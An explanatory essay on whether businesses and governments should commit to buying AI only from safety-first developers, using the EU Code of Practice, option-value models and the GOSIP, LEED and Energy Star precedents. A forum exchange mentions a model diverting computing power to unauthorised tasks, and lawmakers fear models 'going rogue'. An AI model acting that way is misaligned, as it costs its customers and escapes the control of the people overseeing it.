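# Is it too early to commit to buying AI only from companies that put safety first?

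## What a safety purchasing commitment is, and what "too early" means

A purchasing commitment is a buyer's public or contractual promise to buy only from suppliers that meet a stated condition, called the criterion. Buyers have made such promises about cars, computers and clothing. Some people who worry about severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) want businesses, governments and consumers to promise to buy AI only from companies that put safety first. One objection is that AI is changing too fast for anyone to make such a promise sensibly yet.

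A company could sign this commitment today: "From 1 January 2027 we will pay for general-purpose AI models, and for software built on them, only if the model's developer has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice." The Code is voluntary and was drafted by independent experts. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

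The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The company could keep buying from all six, and also from xAI, which signed the safety chapter but declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. It could not buy from Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not on the list.

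The wording leaves some awkward cases. DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download and run without paying, so a promise about what a buyer will pay for does not cover them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, a developer with no plans to build the most advanced kind of model may sign the safety chapter but does not have to, so the promise, read strictly, could exclude a small firm whose models are too weak to pose the dangers in question.

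Signatories of the safety chapter make ten commitments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. They promise to write a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. They must decide whether those risks are acceptable before going ahead with a model, guard the model against theft, send the EU's AI Office a report before putting it on the market, and report serious incidents. Each developer sets its own threshold for an acceptable risk. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

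A signature is therefore a rough stand-in for what the buyer cares about. A safety-prioritising company is a developer that accepts costs or delays to reduce serious risks from its AI. People dispute which companies fit that description, and the list changes with the criterion. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices on 29 September 2026. A buyer who used the accord instead of the Code would add Meta to the list and drop Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. The Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron, followed six weeks later. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms.

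### Forms of commitment

Buyers can favour safer suppliers in weaker and stronger ways. In a boycott, they avoid one supplier but can still use any other, as when some customers gave up ChatGPT in 2026. A boycott is easy to understand and join, but it gives the remaining suppliers little idea of what they would have to do to keep the customer.

A buyer makes a weaker commitment if it only gives safety some weight when scoring bids. Suppose a city scores each bid out of 100 points and reserves 10 of them for safety. A supplier that earns none of the 10 still wins if it leads by more than 10 points on price and quality. The preference does the city little harm if its view of safety turns out to be mistaken, but a supplier with a strong product can ignore the safety points without losing much.

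A minimum condition bars any supplier that fails it from winning the contract, however low its price, but gives suppliers that meet it no advantage for being safer still. For example, the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, sets standards that vendors must meet to access its members' pooled procurement money, as described in Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*.

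An exclusive "buy only from" rule applies the floor to all of the buyer's AI spending, and to the supplier as well as the product. The buyer gives up the right to use an excluded supplier even when no other company can do the job. The pledge above is an exclusive rule with a low floor, since any developer can qualify by signing. A promise to buy only from whichever company a rating ranked first would be an exclusive rule with a very high floor. The objection that it is too early to commit is strongest against exclusive rules, because they leave the buyer the least room to correct a mistake. It barely applies to giving safety a few points in a scoring scheme.

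### Product safety and company conduct

"Safe AI" can mean that a product is safe for its buyer, or that its maker limits the risks it imposes on everyone else. Buyers already have reason to check for the first kind of safety without a pledge, because they bear the consequences when a product fails. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes nearly 30 trials of AI products that a team at the City of San Antonio ran with vendors. Image classifiers trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets, and many products had insecure, badly documented interfaces.

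Company conduct is different. If a developer checks whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon, and holds the model back until it has a remedy, nearly all of the benefit goes to people who never bought anything from it. A formula that Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use to value AI investments makes the gap easy to see:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

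Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value of a purchase to the buyer, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it may vary), and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose λ is 0.5. Supplier A offers an expected $10 million with a standard deviation of $4 million, so its risk-adjusted value is $8 million. Supplier B's product does slightly less but is steadier, with an expected $9.5 million and a standard deviation of $2 million, so its value is $8.5 million. The buyer picks B out of self-interest. Now suppose B's product is as erratic as A's, and B's only advantage is that it behaves far more carefully as a company. B's value drops to $7.5 million, and the buyer picks A. The calculation leaves out the danger to outsiders because, as Tomei and colleagues note, E(X) covers only private returns unless somebody deliberately adds the costs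 that fall on others.

A participant in an online forum discussion about whether safety sells said that, as a customer, they would not care at all how likely a vendor was to cause a catastrophe. They later explained that customers may well care about catastrophe itself, but choosing one vendor over another changes the risk only slightly. All of humanity shares that change, so each customer gives it too little weight, much as companies do with their greenhouse gas emissions. Another participant replied that the two kinds of safety overlap, because a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs its customer money, and the same behaviour may be a sign of much greater danger. The first participant agreed.

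Because of the overlap, ordinary commercial caution will reward some good conduct by accident. It won't reward precautions that the customer never notices, such as guarding a model against theft or delaying a release. For those, a buyer has to decide beforehand that conduct counts. Otherwise a purchasing officer who finds the careless company's bid slightly better or cheaper will have no grounds for turning it down. One buyer's restraint also achieves very little alone. A published commitment at least lets other buyers see the terms and join, and lets suppliers see how much business depends on meeting them.

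### Four meanings of "too early"

People who say it is too early to commit may have any of four worries, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

One worry is that the ranking of suppliers is unstable, so a buyer who commits to the most careful company this year may be tied to a careless one next year. Rapid AI progress does not establish this by itself, because the lead in capability can change hands several times while the same companies remain the more cautious ones. Repeating the same safety assessment over several years would show how often companies change places. The risk also depends on how the commitment is worded. A promise to buy from a named company can become outdated when that company changes, whereas a promise to buy from any company that meets a criterion can include newcomers. For example, developers may sign the EU Code at any time. A promise based on a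 criterion fails only if the criterion stops separating careful companies from careless ones.

Others mean that the risks are not yet known, so a rule written now may guard against the wrong thing. We can check this by comparing the incidents that occur with the dangers listed in earlier rules. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI systems; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other risks. In September 2026, 14 months after the Code came out, the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that recent behaviour by AI models "should serve as a warning shot". They feared that researchers could not reliably stop models from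 "going rogue", which is close to what the Code had called loss of control. The Code listed that danger in good time, but this one example does not show whether rules can cover dangers nobody has thought of. The lawmakers thought that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, and they did not look to customers for the remedy.

The worry about measurement is that nobody can yet tell safe companies from unsafe ones reliably enough to base contracts on the difference. This worry would weaken if independent assessors with the same access to a company reached the same verdict, and if the companies they rated well later had fewer serious incidents. In September 2025, Royall saw little of the testing infrastructure this would require. Accredited laboratories test the water treatment chemicals and emergency equipment that American cities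 buy against recognised standards, but AI had no comparable system of laboratories and certificates. Developers' own figures are a poor substitute. Tomei and colleagues cite research that documented 43 questionable practices in machine learning that misrepresent what AI systems can do but fall short of outright misconduct.

The six companies behind the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A buyer in early 2027 may therefore know that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor concluded.

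The last worry is that buyers cannot yet give up capability without harming themselves. A hospital or a software firm that forgoes the best model while its competitors use it may fall behind. The size of the sacrifice depends on how far the best qualifying supplier trails the best non-qualifying one on the buyer's own tasks, the difference in price, the cost of switching, and how long such gaps tend to last. For the pledge described above, the sacrifice is probably small, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all qualify. But a criterion that nearly every leading developer already meets gives those developers little reason to change. Tightening it would put more pressure on them and require a larger sacrifice from the buyer.

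### Four questions for each case

Past cases provide some evidence of whether early commitments go wrong in these ways. Buyers in other industries have tied their spending to safety, sometimes while the product was still changing quickly, and buyers of AI have begun to do the same. Asking the same four questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

A technology's capability curve is the path of what it can do over time, and being early on it means that large changes are still to come. A purchasing rule that worked for a mature product is weak evidence about AI. Much better evidence comes from rules that worked, or failed, while engineers were still redesigning the product every year or two.

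The criterion might have required a piece of equipment, a test result, a procedure inside the company or only a signed promise, and each of these goes out of date differently. It also matters whether the criterion concerned product safety or company conduct. Buyers who demanded something that protected them had a motive that AI buyers will often lack when the danger falls on strangers.

Buying power is the share of a supplier's sales, present or expected, that the committed buyers control. When Royall's team in San Antonio wrote responsible-AI requirements into the city's purchasing, it soon found that one city had too little leverage, and Royall now argues for joint purchasing by many governments. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the US military, whose annual budget of $916 billion lets it dictate standards to its suppliers, though they add that the cost of complying keeps some competitors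 out. Total spending can mislead, because buying power over an AI developer depends on how much of its revenue comes from the committed buyers. According to Tech Policy Press, American state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, against $586 billion at the federal level, but that spending covered roads and school buses as well as software. The same article puts worldwide revenue from AI for "smart cities" at $693.3 million in 2023.

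A review clause requires a commitment to be re-examined, and allows it to be changed, on set dates or after set events. This answers the complaint that a rule will go out of date, provided that buyers use the clause to update the rule and not to relax it whenever it becomes inconvenient. For a commitment to be enforced, someone must check whether suppliers comply, and those that don't must face a consequence. Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement. The sample pledge has the same weakness, because it does not say what the company will do about an existing contract if the supplier signs the Code and then breaks it. The pledge also has no review date.

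## The argument for waiting

The case for waiting is a reconstruction. Different people have argued for parts of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion. Laid out as premises, it looks like this:

1. AI is changing so fast that the best supplier and the main dangers may be different in a year.
2. A buyer that commits may have to give up a much better product.
3. Nobody can yet measure the safety of AI companies well enough to write a criterion that will last.
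4. A criterion chosen too early is hard to undo.
5. Buyers lose little influence over suppliers by waiting until they know more.

Therefore buyers should wait.

TechNet, an American trade association for technology companies, comes close to holding the first two premises. Its *Comment on GSA Procurement Changes* (2026) objects to AI contract terms proposed by the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. TechNet warned that requirements unique to government could "limit agency access to rapidly evolving AI capabilities", and that young companies would find them hardest to meet. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, published a version of the third premise, that AI's risks are so poorly understood that premature pressure to follow even voluntary safety standards could be ill-conceived. The fourth premise draws on the history of computer networking. Nobody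 cited here argues for the fifth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

### How fast AI is changing

Some of the clearest figures on the pace of change come from *Remote Labor Index* (2025), in which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI measured how much freelance work AI agents could complete without help. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the test as 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An agent's score is the percentage of projects it completes to the standard a client would expect from a professional.

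The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or 6 of 240 projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise came from better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it act. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

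A jump of that size also changes the dangers. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and to direct more than a thousand subordinate agents. A safety test designed for a chatbot that answers one question at a time would miss most of what could go wrong in such a project. The first premise is therefore correct about the speed of change.

The argument is less clearly correct about suppliers. An Anthropic model has had the best score in each round of results since early 2026, first Opus 4.6, then Fable 5, then Fable 5.2. The ranking below first place is less settled. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported the scores that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave on 23 October. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and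 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. A buyer looking for the second-best supplier would have chosen Moonshot from that list and OpenAI from the freelance test. Such shifts would disrupt a commitment to a named company or a rank, but not one based on a criterion.

### What a committed buyer gives up

Suppose a buyer has promised to use only OpenAI and has work resembling the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, or about 50 projects. Opus 5.5 did slightly better at 21.3%, but this buyer can't use it because it is made by Anthropic, as is Fable 5.2. A buyer free to use Fable 5.2 would get 49 more projects done, a difference of 20.5 percentage points. If those projects are of average value, they are worth roughly $29,000 of the $140,000 total, and the committed buyer must pay people to do them or leave them undone. The true loss is somewhat smaller because running Fable 5.2 also costs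 money.

Losing a fifth of this kind of work would seriously hurt a firm that sells it. But the same promise would have made almost no difference in late October, when Anthropic's best score was half a point above OpenAI's, or about one project. It also makes much less difference on other tasks. On FrontierSWE, a programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%, so a buyer tied to Anthropic would have been the one with the weaker model.

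None of this loss occurs if the leading supplier also meets the criterion, as it does under the sample pledge based on the EU Code. TechNet's warning about access therefore applies mainly to criteria that exclude the leading supplier.

A stricter criterion could exclude every leading company. For example, a buyer might insist on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far these models lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on its own index.

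A great deal can change during a three-month lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, a closed model, on Raschka's index. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the freelance projects, less than half its successor's score. The lag may also be longer on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

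Two other drawbacks are easy to overlook. A careful supplier may deliberately sell a weaker product for some purposes. Anthropic, for example, passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, and teams with legitimate work in those fields must apply for fuller access. A buyer with few permitted suppliers also has fewer alternatives when one fails. Anthropic had to apologise to its customers in 2026 when Fable 5 became unavailable for a time.

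Some people who worry about AI tell users simply to use the strongest tools. In a 2024 online discussion about boycotting ChatGPT, one participant argued that an individual's boycott hurts the user far more than it hurts the company. They also claimed that giving less than a dollar a month to AI safety organisations would offset the harm of a $20 subscription, but described this as a strong belief and offered no calculation. Others replied that they had switched to Anthropic once its models were about as good, so the sacrifice was small. Another participant preferred a coordinated boycott, limited to perhaps a month, with a well-known leader and a list of specific grievances. That would be a smaller sacrifice for each user and would send the company a clearer message.

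The advice is sound for one person whose work depends on the best model and whose subscription no company would miss. It works badly for a hospital chain or a group of governments, because a supplier would notice their spending. A supplier also can't learn from a donation what it must change to win back a customer.

### Whether anyone can write the criterion yet

The third premise rests partly on the lack of independent laboratories and certificates that Royall described. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that AI developers also still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds for danger and clear rules about what would trigger a precaution. An auditor can't check whether a company has crossed a threshold that can't be measured. Developers have also changed their safety promises over time, so a criterion that refers to those promises may change meaning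 after the buyer has signed.

Royall answers that buyers can help create the missing tests. Researchers have already built some of the parts. JailbreakBench collects prompts designed to make a model break its rules and compares how well different models resist them, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 points of disclosure. Public agencies still lack requirements suited to their own uses, such as an acceptable error rate for software that drafts police reports. Royall blames the gap largely on weak market incentives and weak regulatory pressure. If that is right, a buyer who waits for the laboratories to act may wait a long time, because they need customers who insist on results.

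Royall favours joint purchasing, which would make the tests worth taking because a vendor that passed would gain access to many governments at once. A committee of the GovAI Coalition has begun to pool vendors' disclosures and draft shared contract templates.

This reply works better for product safety than for company conduct. Royall's priorities are accuracy, security and transparency, and a laboratory can measure the first two by running the product. Running it won't show whether the developer would delay a dangerous model when a competitor was about to release one. Buyers have to rely on cruder checks for conduct. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could see that companies had no measurable thresholds, and a buyer could require companies to publish one. That would be a weak test of safety, but anyone could apply it today.

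The Carnegie Endowment's paper gives the best statement of this premise, but it also shows why someone could accept that present measures are poor and still see no sense in waiting for good ones. Moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risk, and research on those risks "could easily take decades" to mature. The paper therefore proposes that people adopt rough practices early for managing risk and improve them as they learn.

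### GOSIP and the danger of lock-in

A buyer that commits will train its staff and build its software around the suppliers that qualify. After a few years, leaving them may cost more than staying, even if the criterion has turned out to be wrong. A federal buying rule from about 1990 is a natural test case for this problem, known as lock-in.

In the 1980s computers from different manufacturers often could not exchange data. One proposed solution was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of communication rules that international committees had been drafting since the late 1970s. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department had developed its rival, TCP/IP, which the internet still uses. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts that computer makers and governments on several continents expected OSI to win. The computer communications market was young, and its American revenue rose from $46 million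 in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988.

That year the US government adopted a selection of OSI protocols called the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP. From 15 August 1990 federal agencies had to specify them when they bought networking products. One purpose listed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) was to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products. *GOSIP Overview*, a guide for federal agencies from about 1991, calls the government the largest single purchaser of networking components and puts expected procurement in fiscal 1992 at $22.5 billion. It also describes the certified OSI products then on sale as few and immature.

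Many network administrators kept using TCP/IP. According to a history quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), they could do so because the rule covered what agencies bought and did not forbid them to use anything else. One contributor to *OSI*, a thread on an internet history mailing list, recalled hearing that a federal site had to order and pay for GOSIP software but did not have to open the box. TCP/IP was familiar, and companies could implement it for free, while anyone building OSI equipment had to buy the standards on paper, one copy at a time.

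By 1994, the continued spread of TCP/IP had led the government to convene a panel to reconsider the policy (Bradner, *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, 1994). The panel, nine staff members from federal agencies, decided that no single family of protocols met every government need. It advised agencies to choose protocols based on their needs, existing equipment, cost and what the market offered (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, 1994). The requirement to specify GOSIP ended in May 1995 with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), but it may have stopped mattering earlier. Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, recalled in *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) that the mandate had "basically faded out" by 1993, though he warned that his memory might be wrong.

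GOSIP is good evidence that a large, well-advised buyer can pick the wrong criterion while a technology is young. IEEE Spectrum notes that people often tell the OSI story as a warning against setting standards for an immature market. GOSIP is weaker evidence of lock-in, because the government dropped the requirement within five years. Agency heads could grant waivers, and the rule let agencies buy other protocols too "for the indefinite future". The known losses are unused software and wasted effort.

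However, the mistake was probably cheap partly because so many people worked around the rule. If agencies had rebuilt their networks on OSI, switching back would have cost far more. Buyers who keep their commitment are more exposed to lock-in than the agencies were.

GOSIP also had the testing system that AI lacks. NIST said it needed testing procedures because the rule had been adopted, and it planned public registers of products that had passed. There was also a programme to accredit outside laboratories. This supports Royall's claim that a buying rule can lead to the creation of tests, but these tests measured conformity to protocols that many users did not want.

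Regular revision did not save it either. New versions appeared every 12 to 18 months, and each kept all the protocols in the previous version and added more. Officials could extend OSI at each revision but had no occasion to drop it until a separate panel asked whether it was the right choice. AI buyers who want protection from a bad criterion need a review clause that lets them drop it.

The parallel is limited. GOSIP dealt with compatibility, unlike the Orange Book, the US computer security criteria of the same era. A network protocol is more useful the more people use it, so agencies that followed the rule risked cutting themselves off from users of other protocols. A company can use a different AI model from its neighbours without that problem. GOSIP also prescribed a particular design, which a better design could make obsolete. A criterion about conduct, such as reporting serious incidents,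 should survive a change of technology more easily.

### What waiting is worth

The last premise, that buyers lose little by waiting, is easiest to examine with a small model of option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a group of buyers can commit now or a year from now. Committing now gives them influence over suppliers worth B, but with probability q they choose the wrong criterion and lose L. If they wait, they learn the right criterion but lose a share d of the influence, perhaps because suppliers have settled into their habits by then.

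Value of committing now = B − qL

Value of waiting = (1 − d)B

Committing now is better when dB is greater than qL, meaning the influence lost by waiting exceeds the expected loss from a mistake.

The better choice can depend on L. Suppose B is 10, d is 0.4, q is 0.5 and L is 12. Waiting loses 4 units of influence, while committing now has an expected loss from error of 6, so the buyers should wait. If a review clause lets them drop a bad criterion quickly and cuts L to 3, the expected loss from error falls to 1.5 and they should commit. With these values of B, d and q, committing is better whenever L is below 8. A clause like GOSIP's timetable, which could only add requirements, would have left L close to 12.

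Nobody knows B, d or q for AI. Buyers can estimate part of L from their own work, as with the 49 forgone projects, but they can't quantify the harm from rewarding the wrong safety practices. The model also includes all of B even when the criterion is wrong. That is reasonable if suppliers take any commitment as evidence that customers care about safety, but too generous if a bad criterion leads them to produce paperwork.

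The model's most doubtful assumption, that a year's delay reveals the right criterion, favours waiting. The Carnegie Endowment's paper suggests that understanding may take decades. If waiting only reduces the chance of a mistake from 0.5 to 0.3, with L back at 12 and no review clause, the benefit of waiting is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, less than the 4 units of influence lost. In that case the buyers should commit now, even though their criterion is as likely to be wrong as right. People who want to wait therefore need to say what they expect to learn and by when. An auditor's first report on a supplier would be a reason to wait a few months, but a general hope that AI will settle down is a much weaker reason, given the past year's scores.

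Buyers also differ in whose interests they count. Because most of B goes to outsiders, a buyer who cared only about its own returns would set B near zero and wait forever, whatever the state of the technology. For other buyers, the decision depends heavily on d. Those who favour early commitment think d is large because a technology is easiest to steer before its makers' habits are set, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma.

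## The argument for committing early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time people can see the consequences, control "has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote this passage as the core of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

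Collingridge's example was the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that people in 1908 could still easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but changing cars would mean changing many other technologies that have grown up around them.

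Both sides can use this dilemma. A buyer who wants to wait can point out that a rule written for the cars of 1908 would probably have ignored exhaust fumes. A buyer who wants to commit can reply that by the time everyone knew about the fumes, nobody could change cars cheaply. Which mistake is worse, committing too early or too late, depends on whether people learn about AI's dangers faster than AI companies' practices become hard to change.

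Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it with little trouble. For an AI buyer, this favours a commitment with a review clause over a permanent one. But Collingridge also advised people to keep their options open, and a buyer has more options without a commitment.

Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. For example, a hospital that keeps a second AI supplier ready in case its first stops qualifying must pay for that arrangement without knowing whether it will need it. Croy also thinks people are rarely as ignorant as Collingridge assumed. Someone introducing an electric car in 1990 could forecast its effects much better than the carmakers of 1908 could. AI buyers are somewhere in between, because the EU Code already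 lists four dangers but there is much less evidence about which precautions work.

### How a buying rule could change AI companies

In 1992 a product developer at a large computer manufacturer recalled that the company had once considered adding a low-power mode to its main products, but the marketing department had told the developers not to bother. The story comes from ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012), a history of the US government's label for energy-efficient products.

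A buying rule gives safety staff at AI companies a commercial argument for precautions, because they can name the contracts the company will lose without them. They may need such an argument. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, he complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The argument works only if managers value the contracts more than the time a precaution takes. If they believe that the first company to build a much more capable model will win most of the market, they won't delay that model by a month to keep a few customers.

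AI companies do respond to nervous customers in some ways. Tomei and colleagues note that, to keep up their sales, some have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal losses. Those promises protect the customer, though, and cost the company nothing unless something goes wrong.

An early rule could also lead a supplier to invest in precautions before its designs and habits become hard to change. This works only if precautions cost less to adopt early and suppliers expect the rule to last long enough to repay the investment. AI developers replace their models so often that no single design has much time to become hard to change. Company habits, such as who can stop a release or how much computing power the safety team gets, last longer. Early buyers therefore have more reason to set rules about a company's conduct than about the features of a particular model.

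Buyers who demand independent checks create work for auditors and test designers. Tomei and colleagues describe how Zoom hired the outside security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group after its security came under scrutiny during the pandemic, and then strengthened its encryption. AI safety auditors would need similar access to a developer's systems, and enough clients to make a living. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so an auditor who depended on them for income would have a strong reason not to offend any of them. Buyers could reduce that problem by paying for some of the audits themselves.

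Finally, lawmakers may copy a buyers' rule because it gives them wording that suppliers already know how to follow. For AI, this requires buyers to set their rule before lawmakers act. They are already too late on some subjects, since the EU and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the sample pledge takes its criterion from the EU. Buyers' rules are more likely to be copied on subjects that the laws omit or treat vaguely, such as how large a risk is unacceptable.

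### Green buildings in California

The best measurement of whether one group's buying rule changes what others buy comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Most chose LEED, a points-based certificate launched by a non-profit in 1998. The rules did not apply to private developers, so any effect on private building had to be indirect.

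Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so their developers might have chosen LEED anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Prius cars, which they used as a sign of local concern for the environment. They left out California's four largest cities because no other city was similar enough. The data covered 2001 to 2008.

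Cities with a green rule had 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED each year than the matched cities. The average total was 7.4, so this was an increase of roughly 30%. Adopting cities also registered 0.56 more of their own buildings a year, or nearly four extra private buildings for every extra public one. Neighbouring cities without a rule had 12% more private registrations than their own matched group, which makes it less likely that the increase came simply from officials in the adopting cities making it easier for green projects to get permits.

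A stricter test by Simcoe and Toffel, which compared trends before and after each city adopted its rule, gives weaker support. The estimate for neighbouring cities was statistically significant, but the estimate for the adopting cities, though positive, was not. The 30% figure may partly reflect differences between cities that the matching missed.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and contractors who understood LEED, while the architects and contractors were waiting for clients. Cities that adopted the rules gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than matched cities, a 22% increase, though this result was only marginally significant. The effect was no larger in cities with greener voters, which suggests the rules did not work mainly by making people aware of LEED. A separate analysis found that a larger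 supply of professionals led to more green buildings, and that each private green building led to about three more accredited professionals.

This is the closest measured parallel to the hope that AI buyers could create a profession of auditors. However, private property developers had their own reasons to follow the cities. Certified buildings rent for 3% to 5% more, according to studies that Simcoe and Toffel cite, and a company that buys AI from a more careful developer gets no such premium. Governments are also unusually large customers in construction, and LEED was already becoming the leading standard.

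The study counted registrations and did not measure whether the buildings did less harm to the environment. Simcoe and Toffel also warn that a sharp threshold can backfire if suppliers who would have done more settle just above it. The sample pledge carries the same risk, as any minimum condition does.

### Energy Star computers

The US government applied a firmer rule to a product that was changing faster. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the Energy Star label for computers and monitors that used 30 watts or less in sleep mode. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues report in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers paid little attention to the label until April 1993. That month President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy only computers, monitors and printers that met its requirements.

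*Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), the order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 180 days to comply. They could make exceptions case by case, for reasons such as cost or performance, but had to report them every year. The EPA called the federal government the world's largest purchaser of office equipment and put its spending on computer hardware and software at more than $4.1 billion a year.

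By the end of 1994 every major manufacturer had joined and more than 2,000 models qualified, according to ENERGY STAR. The Buildings Energy Data Book's *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012) gives the label's share of the market in later years:

| Year | Computers shipped (millions) | Computers with the label | Monitors with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
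| 1993 | 12.1 | 41% | 19% |
| 1995 | 18.4 | 73% | 93% |
| 1998 | 32.4 | 92% | 95% |
| 1999 | 44.5 | 47% | 48% |
| 2000 | 49.7 | 86% | 95% |
| 2006 | 71.6 | 81% | 78% |
| 2008 | 95.0 | 21% | 84% |
| 2010 | 69.5 | 71% | 43% |

There are no figures from before 1993 and no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the early rise was due to the order. Laptops already had sleep modes to save their batteries, and desktops might have gained them without the order. But Harris and colleagues recall manufacturers scrambling to modify and test their products to avoid losing federal sales, which suggests the order at least sped up the change.

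The EPA kept tightening the requirements. Its agreement with manufacturers, the *Computer Memorandum of Understanding (Version 3.0)*, allowed it to start a review at any time. From July 2000, a new computer with a small power supply had to use 15 watts or less when asleep to earn the label, half the old limit. Models that had already qualified could keep the label. By 2012 the sleep limit had fallen to 2 watts. According to ENERGY STAR, the EPA generally considers a revision once half the products in a category qualify.

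The share of computers with the ENERGY STAR label dropped sharply in 1999, when a new specification took effect, and again after another took effect in July 2007, the date given in ENERGY STAR's *Computers Specification*. It recovered both times. We would expect this pattern if tougher requirements disqualified many products until manufacturers met them, but the figures alone don't prove that explanation.

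The same government was also requiring agencies to buy GOSIP products in 1993, with much less success. Energy Star had the advantage of setting a limit in watts and letting engineers meet it however they liked, whereas GOSIP prescribed particular protocols. Manufacturers could also sell the same efficient computer to everyone, because a sleep mode is useful even if nobody else has one.

But people could defeat both rules after the purchase. Some agencies bought GOSIP software and did not use it, and many offices bought computers with sleep modes and turned the sleep modes off. By 2012 only about 25% of office desktops had their power-saving features turned on, according to ENERGY STAR. An AI buyer could make the same mistake by requiring a developer to have a safety framework without checking whether the developer follows it.

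Congress wrote the federal buying requirement into law in 2005. The Alliance to Save Energy later examined 164 government requests for products that the law covered and found that only 7% fully complied. Of the 25 procurement officials it spoke to, only two knew the requirement in detail and thought they were partly responsible for meeting it. The rule had changed manufacturers' products more reliably than officials' contracts.

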